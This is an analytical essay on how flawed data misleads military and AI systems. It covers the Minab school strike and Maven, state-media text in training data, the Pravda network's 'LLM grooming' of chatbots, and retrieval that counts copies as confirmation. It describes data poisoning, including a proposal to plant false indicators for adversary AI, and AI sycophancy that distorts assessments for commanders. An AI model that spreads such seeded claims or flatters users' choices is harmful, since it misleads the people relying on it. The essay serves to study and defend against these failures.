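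The staff also seems to have treated the entry in the official database as a fact rather than a planning assumption. Planners have a duty to try to confirm their assumptions, so an officer who had written "we assume that this is still a naval facility" would have had a reason to ask for a new photograph.

### Many feeds, one label

Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, according to The Free Press Journal. Most of them have no bearing on what a particular building is for, so a target that comes through the system has not passed 150 checks. Data on fuel, munitions and the position of friendly ships help planners decide how to strike a target. A satellite image can confirm that there is a building at the coordinates, as there was in Minab.

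Radio traffic and military vehicles on the block would have been of little help in checking the building's military label. They would have fitted the label, but with a naval base next door, they would have appeared just as often if the building was a school. Officers coming and going at the gate would not have distinguished a barracks from a school either, because some of the pupils, according to AP, were children of Guard officers who worked at the base.

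Other information may also come from the label. If a system estimates civilian harm partly from a building's recorded function, a school labeled as military will get a low estimate. An officer then sees a military classification, a high priority and a low estimate of civilian deaths, all derived from one line in the database. The public reports do not show whether Maven or the staff calculated the Minab estimate this way. But any interface that shows a source beside the results calculated from it can create the false agreement that Julier and Uhlmann described with their pressure gauge and temperature reading.

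The staff had only as many real checks as there were sources that could have contradicted the label and that somebody consulted. Several sources could have contradicted it. The analyst's comment was in a separate tool. Albergotti notes that an internet search would have turned up the school, and that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. These sources cost almost nothing and did not depend on the DIA. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts now want software to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

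The Pentagon also keeps lists of sites its forces must not strike, such as schools and hospitals. A former official of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office, told AP that staff knew these lists were out of date and that their work to update them stopped when Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office. Outdated protection lists are a poor check on a target list that is also out of date. If a school opened on a former military site after both were last updated, it would be missing from the protection list and the site would still be labelled military on the target list, so a planner would see no conflict between them.

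Specialists in civilian harm might have challenged this agreement, because they start by asking who lives and works around a site. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Pentagon had cut its staff for this work by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No such specialist reviewed the Minab site. The review had become routine but was not compulsory, and Bloomberg leaves open whether it would have prevented the strike. A specialist would probably have added more than another reader of the database, because they would have looked for different evidence.

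### People, software or both

In March, officials mostly blamed people. Investigators had looked at whether AI models or other data-processing software were at fault, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti reported on the news site Semafor that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the thousands of people who collect intelligence and analyse satellite photographs. These sources said the site had probably been on a list that the United States had compiled over decades. Albergotti concludes that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than a human staff.

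That conclusion is about software the military could have used, whereas the software it did use processed the site without preventing the strike. Machine vision may not have done better than the analysts, either. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. Those figures predate the war by about two years and concern recognising objects in images, so they do not show how the newer version would have handled a school with a football field.

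Bloomberg's account in September gave AI a larger role. People familiar with the inquiry said that some Central Command staff had put too much trust in Maven and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this. Such trust would be a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, though here the staff would have been relying on the absence of a warning. If Maven had no function for finding outdated records, the absence of a warning would not have been evidence that a record was current.

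It is unclear how this fits with CNN's report that commanders bypassed alerts about old data. The alerts may have been in different software, or the commanders may have dismissed them before other staff saw the target. One set of sources may also be wrong. The officials and the company all have an interest in where the blame falls, and excessive trust in software reflects less badly on a commander than ignored warnings do.

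Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software was responsible for the strike. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users can come to expect more of an AI system than its contract requires. A program can meet the terms of its contract while its users skip a check because they believe the program performs it.

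Bloomberg reported, according to The Free Press Journal, that after the strike Palantir gave Maven new tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target for reasons to rule it out and for contradictions that people overlooked. The change suggests that the earlier version lacked such tools or had weaker ones, though it is not an admission of fault. The tools' value will depend on which records they can access. If the analyst's comment is still in an unconnected system, a second review of Maven's records will find the same label and no contradiction. Palantir or the Pentagon could test the tools by planting outdated records and counting how many the tools flag.

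Semafor's sources mostly explain where the mistake came from, while Bloomberg's mostly explain why nobody caught it. No published account suggests that software created the military label. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify faulty intelligence that it did not create. It most plausibly does this by increasing the number of targets. If 1 per cent of old entries are dangerously wrong, a list of 50 targets will contain at least one such entry about two times in five, while a list of 1,000 will contain about ten. Software that makes the longer list possible in a few days also leaves less time to look for the errors.

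### What Claude did

Reports conflict over the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which the US version of Maven used. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which Claude scans and summarises relevant documents and Maven uses the results. The Washington Post attributes the suggestions, coordinates and rankings to Maven, and says combining Maven with Claude sped up the campaign.

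The reports may conflict partly because they use different words for the same work. If a model reads thousands of documents and lists the places that seem important, one reporter may call this summarising and another may call it suggesting targets. The figure of 1,000 is also close to the number of targets that US forces struck that day, so somebody may have credited Claude with the whole list. The New York Times and Semafor reports are better evidence because they drew on their own sources, but those sources were also anonymous.

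None of these accounts says that Claude processed the Minab record. If Claude did summarise documents with the old classification, an officer might have mistaken the summary for independent confirmation, but nobody has reported that this happened.

### Belgrade, and the missing comparison

In 1999, during the Kosovo war, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. According to The New York Times's report on Minab, George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was spread thin. A wrong record and a chain of people who each trusted the one before were enough to cause the strike without an AI system like Maven.

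The Belgrade case makes it hard to call AI the cause of the Minab strike, but it does not show that AI made no difference. Measuring the difference would require knowing how often reviewers miss wrong entries with and without Maven, at the same pace and staffing level. The first day alone involved more than 1,000 targets, and the Pentagon has not said how many of their records were out of date or how many mistakes reviewers caught in time. Minab became known because so many children died there, and a wrong entry that led to a strike on an empty warehouse would probably have received no press coverage.

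Official records of earlier strikes may not provide the comparison either. Airwars reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose targets. When Airwars asked about an earlier strike that killed a civilian, Central Command said it could not tell whether AI had been involved.

By early July, the military had not ordered the usual full review of the intelligence on the Minab strike, according to Cohen. In such a review, analysts, typically from the DIA, go through all the satellite images and other sources on a strike. A US official told CNN that the internal investigation was meant to replace this review. The investigators had submitted their findings to Central Command in April. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the Pentagon intended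 to withhold the report until after the congressional elections at the earliest. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon says the investigation is still going on.

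## How narrow training data shapes what a model takes to be true

The wrong entry for the Minab school was in a database, and an officer who opened it could have asked how old it was. A false statement that a language model learned in training is harder to check because the model does not record which document the statement came from.

Training adjusts a model to predict a body of text, so a statement that appears many times in that text influences the model more than one that appears once. Suppose a hundred web pages give a weight limit for the bridge in the river example. Eighty give seventy tonnes, copied from a ministry's press release. The other twenty, written by engineers who measured the bridge, give seventeen. A model that predicted these pages perfectly would write "seventy" 80 per cent of the time. If its operators set it to always choose the most likely word, it would write "seventy"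 every time. Real models follow the counts less exactly because they also draw on context and related text, but the more often a phrase occurs, the more readily they memorise it.

A model cannot learn an account that is missing from its training data. Suppose a ministry gives a figure in a press release and makes engineers take down web pages that dispute it. A model trained on what remains will give the ministry's figure without any hint that anyone disagreed. Someone who reads the press release can see that the ministry wrote it and allow for the ministry's interests, but someone who reads the model's answer can't, because the answer gives the number without its source.

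A government that controls the press can publish the same text repeatedly and remove reports that contradict it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) presents six studies, focused mainly on China, of whether this already affects the models people use.

### State text in the training data

China's Publicity Department, a Communist Party body, sends newspapers scripts to print. Researchers combined about 530,000 articles that followed such scripts with almost 200,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's thought, and called this material state-coordinated media. They then searched for its wording in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, which contains 189 million Chinese documents. They counted two documents as a match if the pair shared enough five-word sequences that human readers would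 generally suspect copying.

About 3.1 million documents (1.64 per cent) matched, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was close to this average for pages about football and the weather, but was 3 to 24 per cent for pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions. An average over a whole collection can therefore greatly understate how much a model depends on one source for the subjects a military staff would ask about.

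Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The wording had spread to other parts of the web, and it remained in CulturaX after duplicates were removed.

Companies do not publish the training data of their commercial models, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the models' answers. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated articles, gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models completed the phrase nearly word for word. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text, so they had probably seen the material in training. The researchers picked phrases that a model was likely to memorise, so the rates do not measure how much of the training data came from the state, and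 a model that completes a phrase may still contradict it in other answers.

### What added training changed

The third study tested the effect of the text directly by changing a model's training data. The researchers took a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese, and trained copies of it further on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One copy was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and from the same years, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. All the copies then received the same English training in how to answer questions. For each of 144 political prompts about China, GPT-4o judged whether each copy's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

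Training on only 6,400 scripted articles made the answers in Chinese more favourable almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on ordinary web text answered yes, but the copy trained on scripted news answered that China was a democracy.

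The copies differed only in their added text, so that text must have caused the difference in their answers. The experiment does not show how large the effect would be in a commercial model. The Llama copies were trained on the Chinese documents last, and later text tends to influence a model more, whereas a company may mix such documents with trillions of other words. The 80 per cent figure also measures only how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much.

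The effect was strongest in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, more weakly, to Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese. English showed some effect too. A model can therefore answer the same question differently depending on the language in which it is asked.

### The audits in Chinese and English

The researchers used this difference to examine commercial models whose training they could not change. They asked the same political questions in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that the nine research assistants judging them could not tell which was which. The assistants chose GPT-3.5's Chinese answer as the more favourable one 75 per cent of the time when the question was about China and 53 per cent of the time for other questions, which is close to chance.

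The researchers also used language models as judges, and these chose the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China in 69 per cent of cases for Claude Sonnet and 88 per cent for Claude Opus, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in between. Several models' answers were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but not clearly to Britain or the United States, so the Chinese answers did not favour every government. Real users' questions about Xi or the Communist Party gave similar results.

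The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its national language, so that one country's press probably supplies much of the text in that language. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to four models, in English and in the local language. Where the press was less free, the local-language answers tended to be more favourable to the government than the English ones. Where it was freest, they were about the same or slightly less favourable.

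This last result is a correlation, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much their people write online. The Chinese and English audits changed only the language of the question, so they do show that language affects the answer, but they cannot show why. Chinese writers might be more favourable to their government even without state direction, and companies might tune their models differently in each language.

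The researchers argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six studies together. This seems right, although the studies are not fully independent, because four rely at least partly on language models as judges and a bias in the judges would affect all four. For one study, the researchers compared the judges with human ratings and found that correcting for the judges' errors changed little.

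The original audits used older models, but Messing, one of the researchers, has since repeated several of them on current models and published the results on his website, without peer review. Across 38 countries, he found that the less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the local-language answers tended to be compared with the English ones (a correlation of −0.89 with press freedom). Newer models also completed the state-coordinated phrases much more often. Larger models generally memorise more, so this need not mean that companies now train on more state text.

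Among nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. An officer who compared its answers in the two languages might find little difference and wrongly conclude that it had no slant. Its slant may also come from deliberate tuning, since the Chinese government regulates the company directly.

For military planning, the main limitation of these studies is that they measured how favourable an answer was to a government, not whether it was true. A model could praise the Communist Party and still give the right number of Chinese landing ships. The slant may extend to judgements that planners need, such as how well an army would fight, but the studies did not test this.

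### State media by language

There is so much Chinese text online that any one source is diluted, but in smaller languages a few outlets can supply much of the text that exists. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) measured this with WorldStateMedia, a dataset of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. The articles come from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open collections that developers use for training. The dataset includes public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, so the researchers separated these from government-controlled outlets.

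| Language | Share of web pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Pashto | 5.9% | 31.2% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

A planning staff is most likely to rely on a model for a language that few of its officers can read, such as Pashto or Khmer. The model may have learned from the fewest sources in these languages, and the officers are least able to notice the resulting errors.

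The share is only 1.0 per cent for Russian and 0.2 per cent for Chinese. The Chinese figure is much lower than the 1.64 per cent in CulturaX, partly because Li and colleagues counted pages by web address, which misses every copy on someone else's site, while Waight and colleagues counted by wording. The two studies also used different collections and lists of sources, so the figures are not directly comparable.

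State media's share of English-language pages in the web data fell from 0.36 per cent in 2013 to 0.19 per cent in 2025. Among those state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39 to 93 per cent. Much of the rise came after mid-2024, when independent outlets blocked the software that collects web pages and their page counts fell several-fold. Blocking protects a publisher's work, but it also leaves a gap in the training data, much as censorship would.

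The exact percentages depend on which year's labels are used. The researchers applied the 2025 classification to all years, and it counts the US agency that runs Voice of America as controlled. With the 2022 labels, the rise is from 33 to 82 per cent.

Governments also differ greatly in how much they publish. To compare Russian and Ukrainian reporting, the researchers used about 216,000 English articles from controlled Russian outlets and 4,000 from Ukrainian ones. On most topics connected with Crimea, 95 to 99 per cent of the factual statements came from the Russian side. The imbalance was much smaller in the two countries' own languages. Private newspapers also cover Crimea in English, so a model's English training data would be less one-sided, but a document store that a staff filled with free official sources might be just as one-sided.

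### Retrieval from state media

Retrieval can introduce a slant even if training did not. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. Four models, all now several generations old, received state-media articles before they answered. In one arrangement, the language of the question determined the source, so a question about Crimea retrieved only Russian outlets when asked in Russian and only Ukrainian outlets when asked in Ukrainian. In the other, every question retrieved articles from the outlets of all the countries that claimed the territory.

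When the articles came from one country's outlets, the models' answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest when the articles were in English and written for foreign readers. This could be because such articles are more partisan or because English text influences models more, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

Pooling the outlets made every model's answers more consistent across languages, but the pooled answers also agreed least with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the standard of truth. A military staff that judged its tools by whether their answers agreed would therefore have preferred the setup that scored worst on accuracy.

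The test used Wikipedia as its standard, so retrieving from Wikipedia was likely to improve agreement, and it did in seven of eight settings. Retrieving from state media reduced agreement in eight of sixteen settings and raised it in two. Ownership of disputed land is also an unusual kind of fact, because the claimants disagree about law and history as well as about who controls the ground. The test shows that the choice of sources can change an answer, but the result might be different for a question about the strength of a bridge.

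### What a filter removes

Developers can try to remove propaganda before training. Tilde, a Latvian company, did this for a model that covers 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers first removed sites on blacklists of domains linked to propaganda and disinformation, many of which the EU bans. The remaining data still contained Russian text with strongly anti-Western views and propaganda against Ukraine. This fits the finding from CulturaX, where blocking all known government and news sites would have missed 88 per cent of the matching documents.

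They therefore used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 clusters by which words tend to occur together. They then removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics. These clusters held about 5 per cent of all Russian documents.

Sorting documents this way identifies their topic, but not which side they take or whether they are true. The words "shelling", "brigade" and "Kharkiv" may appear in a Russian ministry's statement, an exiled journalist's investigation and the diary of a Ukrainian who writes in Russian. Bergmanis and colleagues report the share of documents they removed, but not how many of these were propaganda. If 80 per cent were, the other 20 per cent may have included Russian-language accounts that contradicted the state's version.

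This is probably a good trade-off for a model whose main purpose is to write correct Latvian or Estonian. It would be a worse one for an intelligence staff adapting the model to Russian military writing, because the staff would ask about war, history and geopolitics. The model could still answer from English or Polish text, but its answers would draw less on how Russians themselves describe the war. Propaganda is also evidence of what a government wants its people to believe. A staff might do better to keep such text and label its origin, although labeling the training data does not guarantee that the label will appear in the model's answers.

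The topic filter covered only Russian. Tilde's sources include FineWeb-2, and Li and colleagues found that state media supply 5 to 7 per cent of FineWeb-2's Serbian pages, nearly all from controlled outlets. Tilde also repeated its Serbian text about twice in training to make up for the small amount, a common practice for smaller languages. Unless the blacklists caught the Serbian outlets, this repeated their claims as well.

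### China's military AI and Taiwan

An armed force can also narrow its own training data. China's People's Liberation Army last fought a major war in 1979 and is turning to simulations and predictive software partly to make up for its lack of experience. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* describes how this could go wrong. Chinese intelligence officers have reason to fear contradicting their leaders, so they may soften their reports. If planning software learns from those reports, it may overestimate Chinese forces in a conflict over Taiwan. China's leaders could then enter a war with a false sense of superiority.

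On this argument, the software would pass on the officers' mistakes and also make them harder to catch. A leader who doubted his officers might turn to the software for a second opinion. If its forecast came from their reports, it would match those reports whether or not they were right, and the leader would have no reason to look further.

Political scientist Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, connects the problem to Xi's purge of his generals. In 2022 Xi appointed six men to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, and only one remains. Lim argues that an officer who has watched his superiors disappear will exaggerate how ready his unit is. Systems that learn from reports on readiness, supplies and personnel would reproduce the exaggeration. Software that recognises ships in satellite images would be much less exposed,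 because readiness reports are not among its main inputs. The danger is therefore greatest in the tools that help commanders decide whether a plan is feasible.

Some evidence suggests that the reports are unreliable. Lim notes that military regulations from the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". He also searched about 57,000 articles on AI, command or party control in PLA Daily, the military's newspaper. About 340 of them linked AI to the quality or handling of data, but none connected political pressure on officers to the data that military AI learns from.

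The newspaper prints nothing without official approval, so the connection could be missing from its pages because officers do not see it or because they are not allowed to mention it. Lim accepts that open sources cannot show which explanation is right, but argues that the omission matters either way, because the PLA cannot work on a problem in its own press if it cannot name the problem there. Officers might still discuss it in classified documents, which a search of newspapers would not find.

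The training data for the PLA's systems is largely unknown. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, describes a patent from a state-owned Chinese arms research institute for a military language model. The institute proposes to train an existing Chinese model further on intelligence from human sources, intercepted signals, satellite images and public material. Waight and colleagues did something similar to Llama, and a few thousand documents were enough to change its answers. But the patent does not prove that anyone uses the military model. Intercepted signals and satellite images would also give that model some evidence that Chinese officers had not written.

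The PLA also has access to foreign models. Haver reports that PLA researchers and civilian colleagues built an intelligence model on Meta's Llama, and that procurement records from early 2025 point to rapid adoption of DeepSeek. When Waight and colleagues compared an earlier DeepSeek model with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China on 99 per cent of prompts. A Chinese staff that used both models would have some chance of noticing where their answers differed, though it might trust the foreign model less.

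These arguments are based on incentives, not on a reported case in which political filtering caused a Chinese planning system to produce a false forecast. Nobody has published a test of such a system. The same incentives would distort a human staff's advice, so the added harm from AI depends on whether leaders trust a forecast more because a machine produced it.

### The PLA's warning about sycophancy

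The PLA has publicly discussed a related problem, sycophancy, in which AI models cater to their users' preferences and even endorse blatant errors. PLA Daily called this a "severe threat", according to Liu in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. It could create "information cocoons" in which a commander hears only what he already believes. The PLA Daily article warned that a model might support a choice the commander had already made by distorting its assessments and leaving out alternatives.

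Sycophancy can occur even when the training data are broad, because people who rate a model's answers during training may prefer answers that agree with them. Suppose a commander asks whether a landing on a beach would succeed, and his wording shows that he hopes so. If the model would say yes whatever the facts were, its answer gives him no evidence about the landing. Narrow training data would make the problem worse, because even if he asked for objections, the model could offer only those it had learned.

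According to Liu, the article blames training methods and user feedback. That fits Lim's observation that PLA Daily discusses technical causes of bad data but not political ones. The article warns about what could happen and gives no example of a sycophantic model misleading a Chinese commander.

### Models trained mostly on English and Western sources

The same question applies to Western armed forces. English dominates the training data of most large models. Even for EuroLLM, a model designed for European languages, about half of the training data is in English and another 27 per cent is in five major Western European languages, according to Bergmanis and colleagues.

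Some Chinese researchers have made the Western argument in reverse. Haver describes an article in which researchers at a Chinese police university warned that ChatGPT had learned largely from English text and could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. They also objected to "ideological neutrality", so they seem to have been at least as concerned with party control as with accuracy. Still, they describe the same mechanism that Waight and colleagues tested on Llama.

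Waight and colleagues mostly used English answers as the baseline, but a difference between two answers does not show which is more accurate. The pattern across countries remained when they replaced English with Spanish or Chinese, so it does not depend on a peculiarity of English. But they cite research that competition between media outlets can create demand for negative news. If English-language coverage of the PLA, such as Lim's article, dwells on purges and corruption, a model that learned from it might underestimate Chinese forces, just as a model that learned from PLA reports might overestimate them.

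English text comes from many competing publishers, and few governments can silence them all, so a model trained on it is more likely to learn that a claim is disputed. This advantage is smaller for military subjects, where many writers depend on the same official briefings, satellite companies and think tanks, and share a doctrine that shapes what they look for.

Western governments could also introduce false information into the text their own models learn from. The Foreign Policy Research Institute suggests that the United States and its allies should place false indicators in public sources to mislead Chinese military AI. Web crawlers that gather training data for American companies would collect the same pages. Analysts with access to the secret plan could discount the false indicators, but a commercial model could not distinguish them from real reports.

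Secrecy can leave the same kind of gap as censorship. In early 2003, American officials publicly repeated Curveball's claim about mobile weapons laboratories, and newspapers around the world reported it. Training a language model on the English-language press of that time would have given it many copies of the claim but almost nothing about the doubts over Curveball himself, because those were in classified files. Adding more newspapers would mostly have added more copies of the claim.

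## How retrieved copies pass for agreement, and how to find them

Connecting a staff's language model to a large document store may not make up for narrow training data. If many documents in the store repeat one report, most of the passages that the search software selects may be copies, and the answer will cite each copy separately.

### From a question to five citations

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the stored documents into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents what the passage is about. It later converts the question the same way and compares the lists. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) uses cosine similarity, a common measure that is close to 1 for texts with very similar content and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The software keeps the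 highest-scoring passages, often three to ten. The language model then answers from them and adds numbered citations to its claims.

Suppose an officer asks how much weight the bridge in the river example can carry. Six passages in the store, all copied from the clerk's entry in the engineering database, give seventy tonnes and score between 0.81 and 0.84. An engineer who measured the bridge wrote that it can carry seventeen, but her report is mostly about cracks in the piers and scores 0.78. If the software keeps the top five passages, all five will give seventy tonnes and the model won't receive the engineer's report.

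The engineer's report drops out at the selection step. The software compares each passage with the question but not with the other passages, so the fifth copy doesn't score lower for repeating the first. Copies also have similar wording and therefore similar scores, so if one ranks above her report, the others probably will too. Keeping seven passages would include her report, but the model would then receive six passages against her one.

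Some software compares the passages with one another. A procedure called maximal marginal relevance adds passages one at a time, giving priority to those that differ from the ones already chosen. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) used it in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* to pick varied source texts for a set of test questions. In a headquarters, it would remove most word-for-word copies, but it could still keep a rewritten copy. It might also drop a report from a second engineer because it resembled the first engineer's, even though the second report would be real confirmation.

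A model that receives five matching passages has no sign of disagreement, so it will probably state the figure without reservation and may not say who supplied it. Zhou and Qian (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that a summary can present evidence from an interested source as if it were independent, such as when a company compares its own product with a rival's.

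Each passage has its own title and address, so each gets its own citation. An officer who opens all five will find that each gives seventy tonnes. Software that checks whether citations support the claim will find nothing wrong either.

This happens often in at least one commercial product. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. In 33 per cent, Yuanbao cited several web pages that all came from one source. In another 12.5 per cent, it ignored a conflict between documents it had retrieved. All 256 answers had already passed a check for correctness, so the audit does not show how often copies lead to wrong answers. The data are mainly Chinese, and rates in other services could be quite different.

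### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites that look like separate news outlets, produces copies on a very large scale. Bergmanis and colleagues recount that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the sites do no original reporting. They republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and they put out more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that about 40 of the sites are in Russian and have names that refer to Ukrainian cities and regions, such as Kherson-News.ru. An officer who saw that name in a citation might take it for a local newspaper.

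In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit that tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33 per cent of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, they identified the material as disinformation in 48 per cent of cases and gave inconclusive answers in 18 per cent.

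*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study by Alyukov, Makhortykh and two colleagues, found a much lower rate in October 2025. The researchers wrote in an Al Jazeera article, *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, that their prompts produced false claims only 5 per cent of the time. The chatbots referred to Pravda sites in 8 per cent of answers, mostly to debunk them.

Sadeghi and Blachez attribute the problem to a deliberate effort to get false claims into the data that chatbots retrieve. Such an effort is often called LLM grooming when it aims to influence what models learn or repeat. Alyukov and his colleagues found little evidence that grooming works and instead blame data voids, subjects that credible outlets have covered little. References to Pravda sites were concentrated in answers to questions about these subjects.

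Data voids are a plausible explanation because software without a minimum score returns five passages when asked for five, even if all of them are poor. A single page, rather than an entire network of sites, may be enough. Einarsson and colleagues mention a recent case in which a journalist put an invented claim on a personal page, and mainstream AI assistants repeated it as fact within a day.

The audits' rates may differ largely because the audits asked different questions. Suppose chatbots repeat false claims 40 per cent of the time on obscure subjects and 2 per cent of the time on well-covered ones. An audit with 80 per cent obscure questions would report a rate of about 32 per cent, while one with 10 per cent would report about 6 per cent, and both would be correct. But the choice of questions may not explain the whole difference, because the later study also included claims from NewsGuard's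 audit. *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) lists one of them, that Zelensky had banned Truth Social, as drawing no references to Pravda sites. Developers may have improved their chatbots or blocked the sites in the months between the audits.

The later study cannot separate the effects of training and retrieval. All its chatbots could search the web and decided when to do so, as Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Additional methodological details*. A false claim could therefore have come from a page the chatbot had just found or from its training data.

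*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may also target data voids deliberately. Riddle, an outlet that covers Russia, argues that the two audits do not contradict each other, because propaganda is most effective where little else exists. A planning staff will often ask about obscure subjects, such as a small depot or a little-known militia commander. The rate on those questions, which neither audit aimed to measure, could be well above 5 per cent.

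Lawfare, Alliance for Securing Democracy, The Decoder, and Bergmanis and colleagues all cite NewsGuard's audit, so a reader who finds the result in all four places still has only one audit. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* cites it too, but DFRLab's researchers also questioned ChatGPT and Gemini and found material from the Pravda network in the answers. Their test adds some independent evidence that the problem exists, but doesn't show how common it is.

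### Machine-written text as new evidence

A copied claim can gain credibility when a more trusted source repeats it. DFRLab found that Wikipedia articles cite Pravda sites. A model that retrieves or learns from such an article receives the site's claim from Wikipedia, which most readers trust far more than an unknown news site.

Language models make it easier for copies to pass for agreement because they reword what they copy. In the river example, an officer saves the model's answer of seventy tonnes in the document store under the title "Crossing assessment". The next day a colleague asks whether the bridge can take tanks. The saved answer will probably rank high because it was written to answer almost the same question. It has the headquarters' name on it and may not mention the engineering database. Software that looks for matching sentences may miss the connection because the wording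 is new.

The saved answer is also dated later than the engineer's report. Zhao and colleagues instruct their evaluation software to treat more recent information as generally more accurate when sources conflict about facts that change quickly. This is sensible for observations, but a summary written today may rest on an observation from last year. A staff using this rule needs the date of the observation as well as the date of the document.

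Something similar happened in Einarsson and colleagues' test of a public information service in Iceland. The system's most-cited website was an aggregator compiled with the help of a language model. The researchers had also used this site to generate their test questions and to supply the list of trusted websites in the system's instructions, so it influenced both the questions and the answers, a risk they acknowledge. It was not an especially bad source, since reviewers objected to it in only 10 per cent of its citations.

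In *Anchoring Intelligence*, Krohley (2025) warns that machine-written posts and articles will fill the open sources that US military AI systems use to analyze civilian populations. He argues this without measuring how much machine-written text has already reached those systems. He proposes that the military use its own AI to detect such text.

Labelling machine-written text when it enters a store is easier than detecting it later, but labels give only limited protection. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon multiplied each document's similarity score by a weight for its type of source, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work to 0.30 for AI-generated text. They tested this on 120 health documents, ten of which they had written to mislead. The average share of misleading documents in the top five results fell only from 32 to 28 per cent, and it rose for two of the ten questions. The test is too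 small to give a reliable rate. The researchers also note that an adversary could avoid the low weight by labelling a false document as a trusted type of source.

### Grouping documents by evidence root

To find copies, an analyst can check where each document got its information. Zhao and colleagues use the term "evidence root" for the original observation or record behind a source's support for a claim. Two documents share a root if one reposts or paraphrases the other, or if both draw on the same press release or dataset. They have different roots if separate people interviewed witnesses, took measurements or collected data, even about the same event. A report that "several outlets say" something adds no root of its own.

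A staff could sort its reports of charges on the bridge in this way. The first three rest on the same villager as before.

| Document | Where it got the claim | Evidence root |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol report | A villager | The villager |
| Daily summary | The patrol report | The villager |
| Saved answer from a language model | The daily summary | The villager |
| Image analyst's note | A drone photograph | The photograph |
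| Allied briefing | "Local residents" | Unknown |

The staff has two known original sources. The allied briefing may rest on a third, or the local residents it cites may be the same villager. Until someone asks the ally where its information came from, the staff should not count the briefing as further confirmation.

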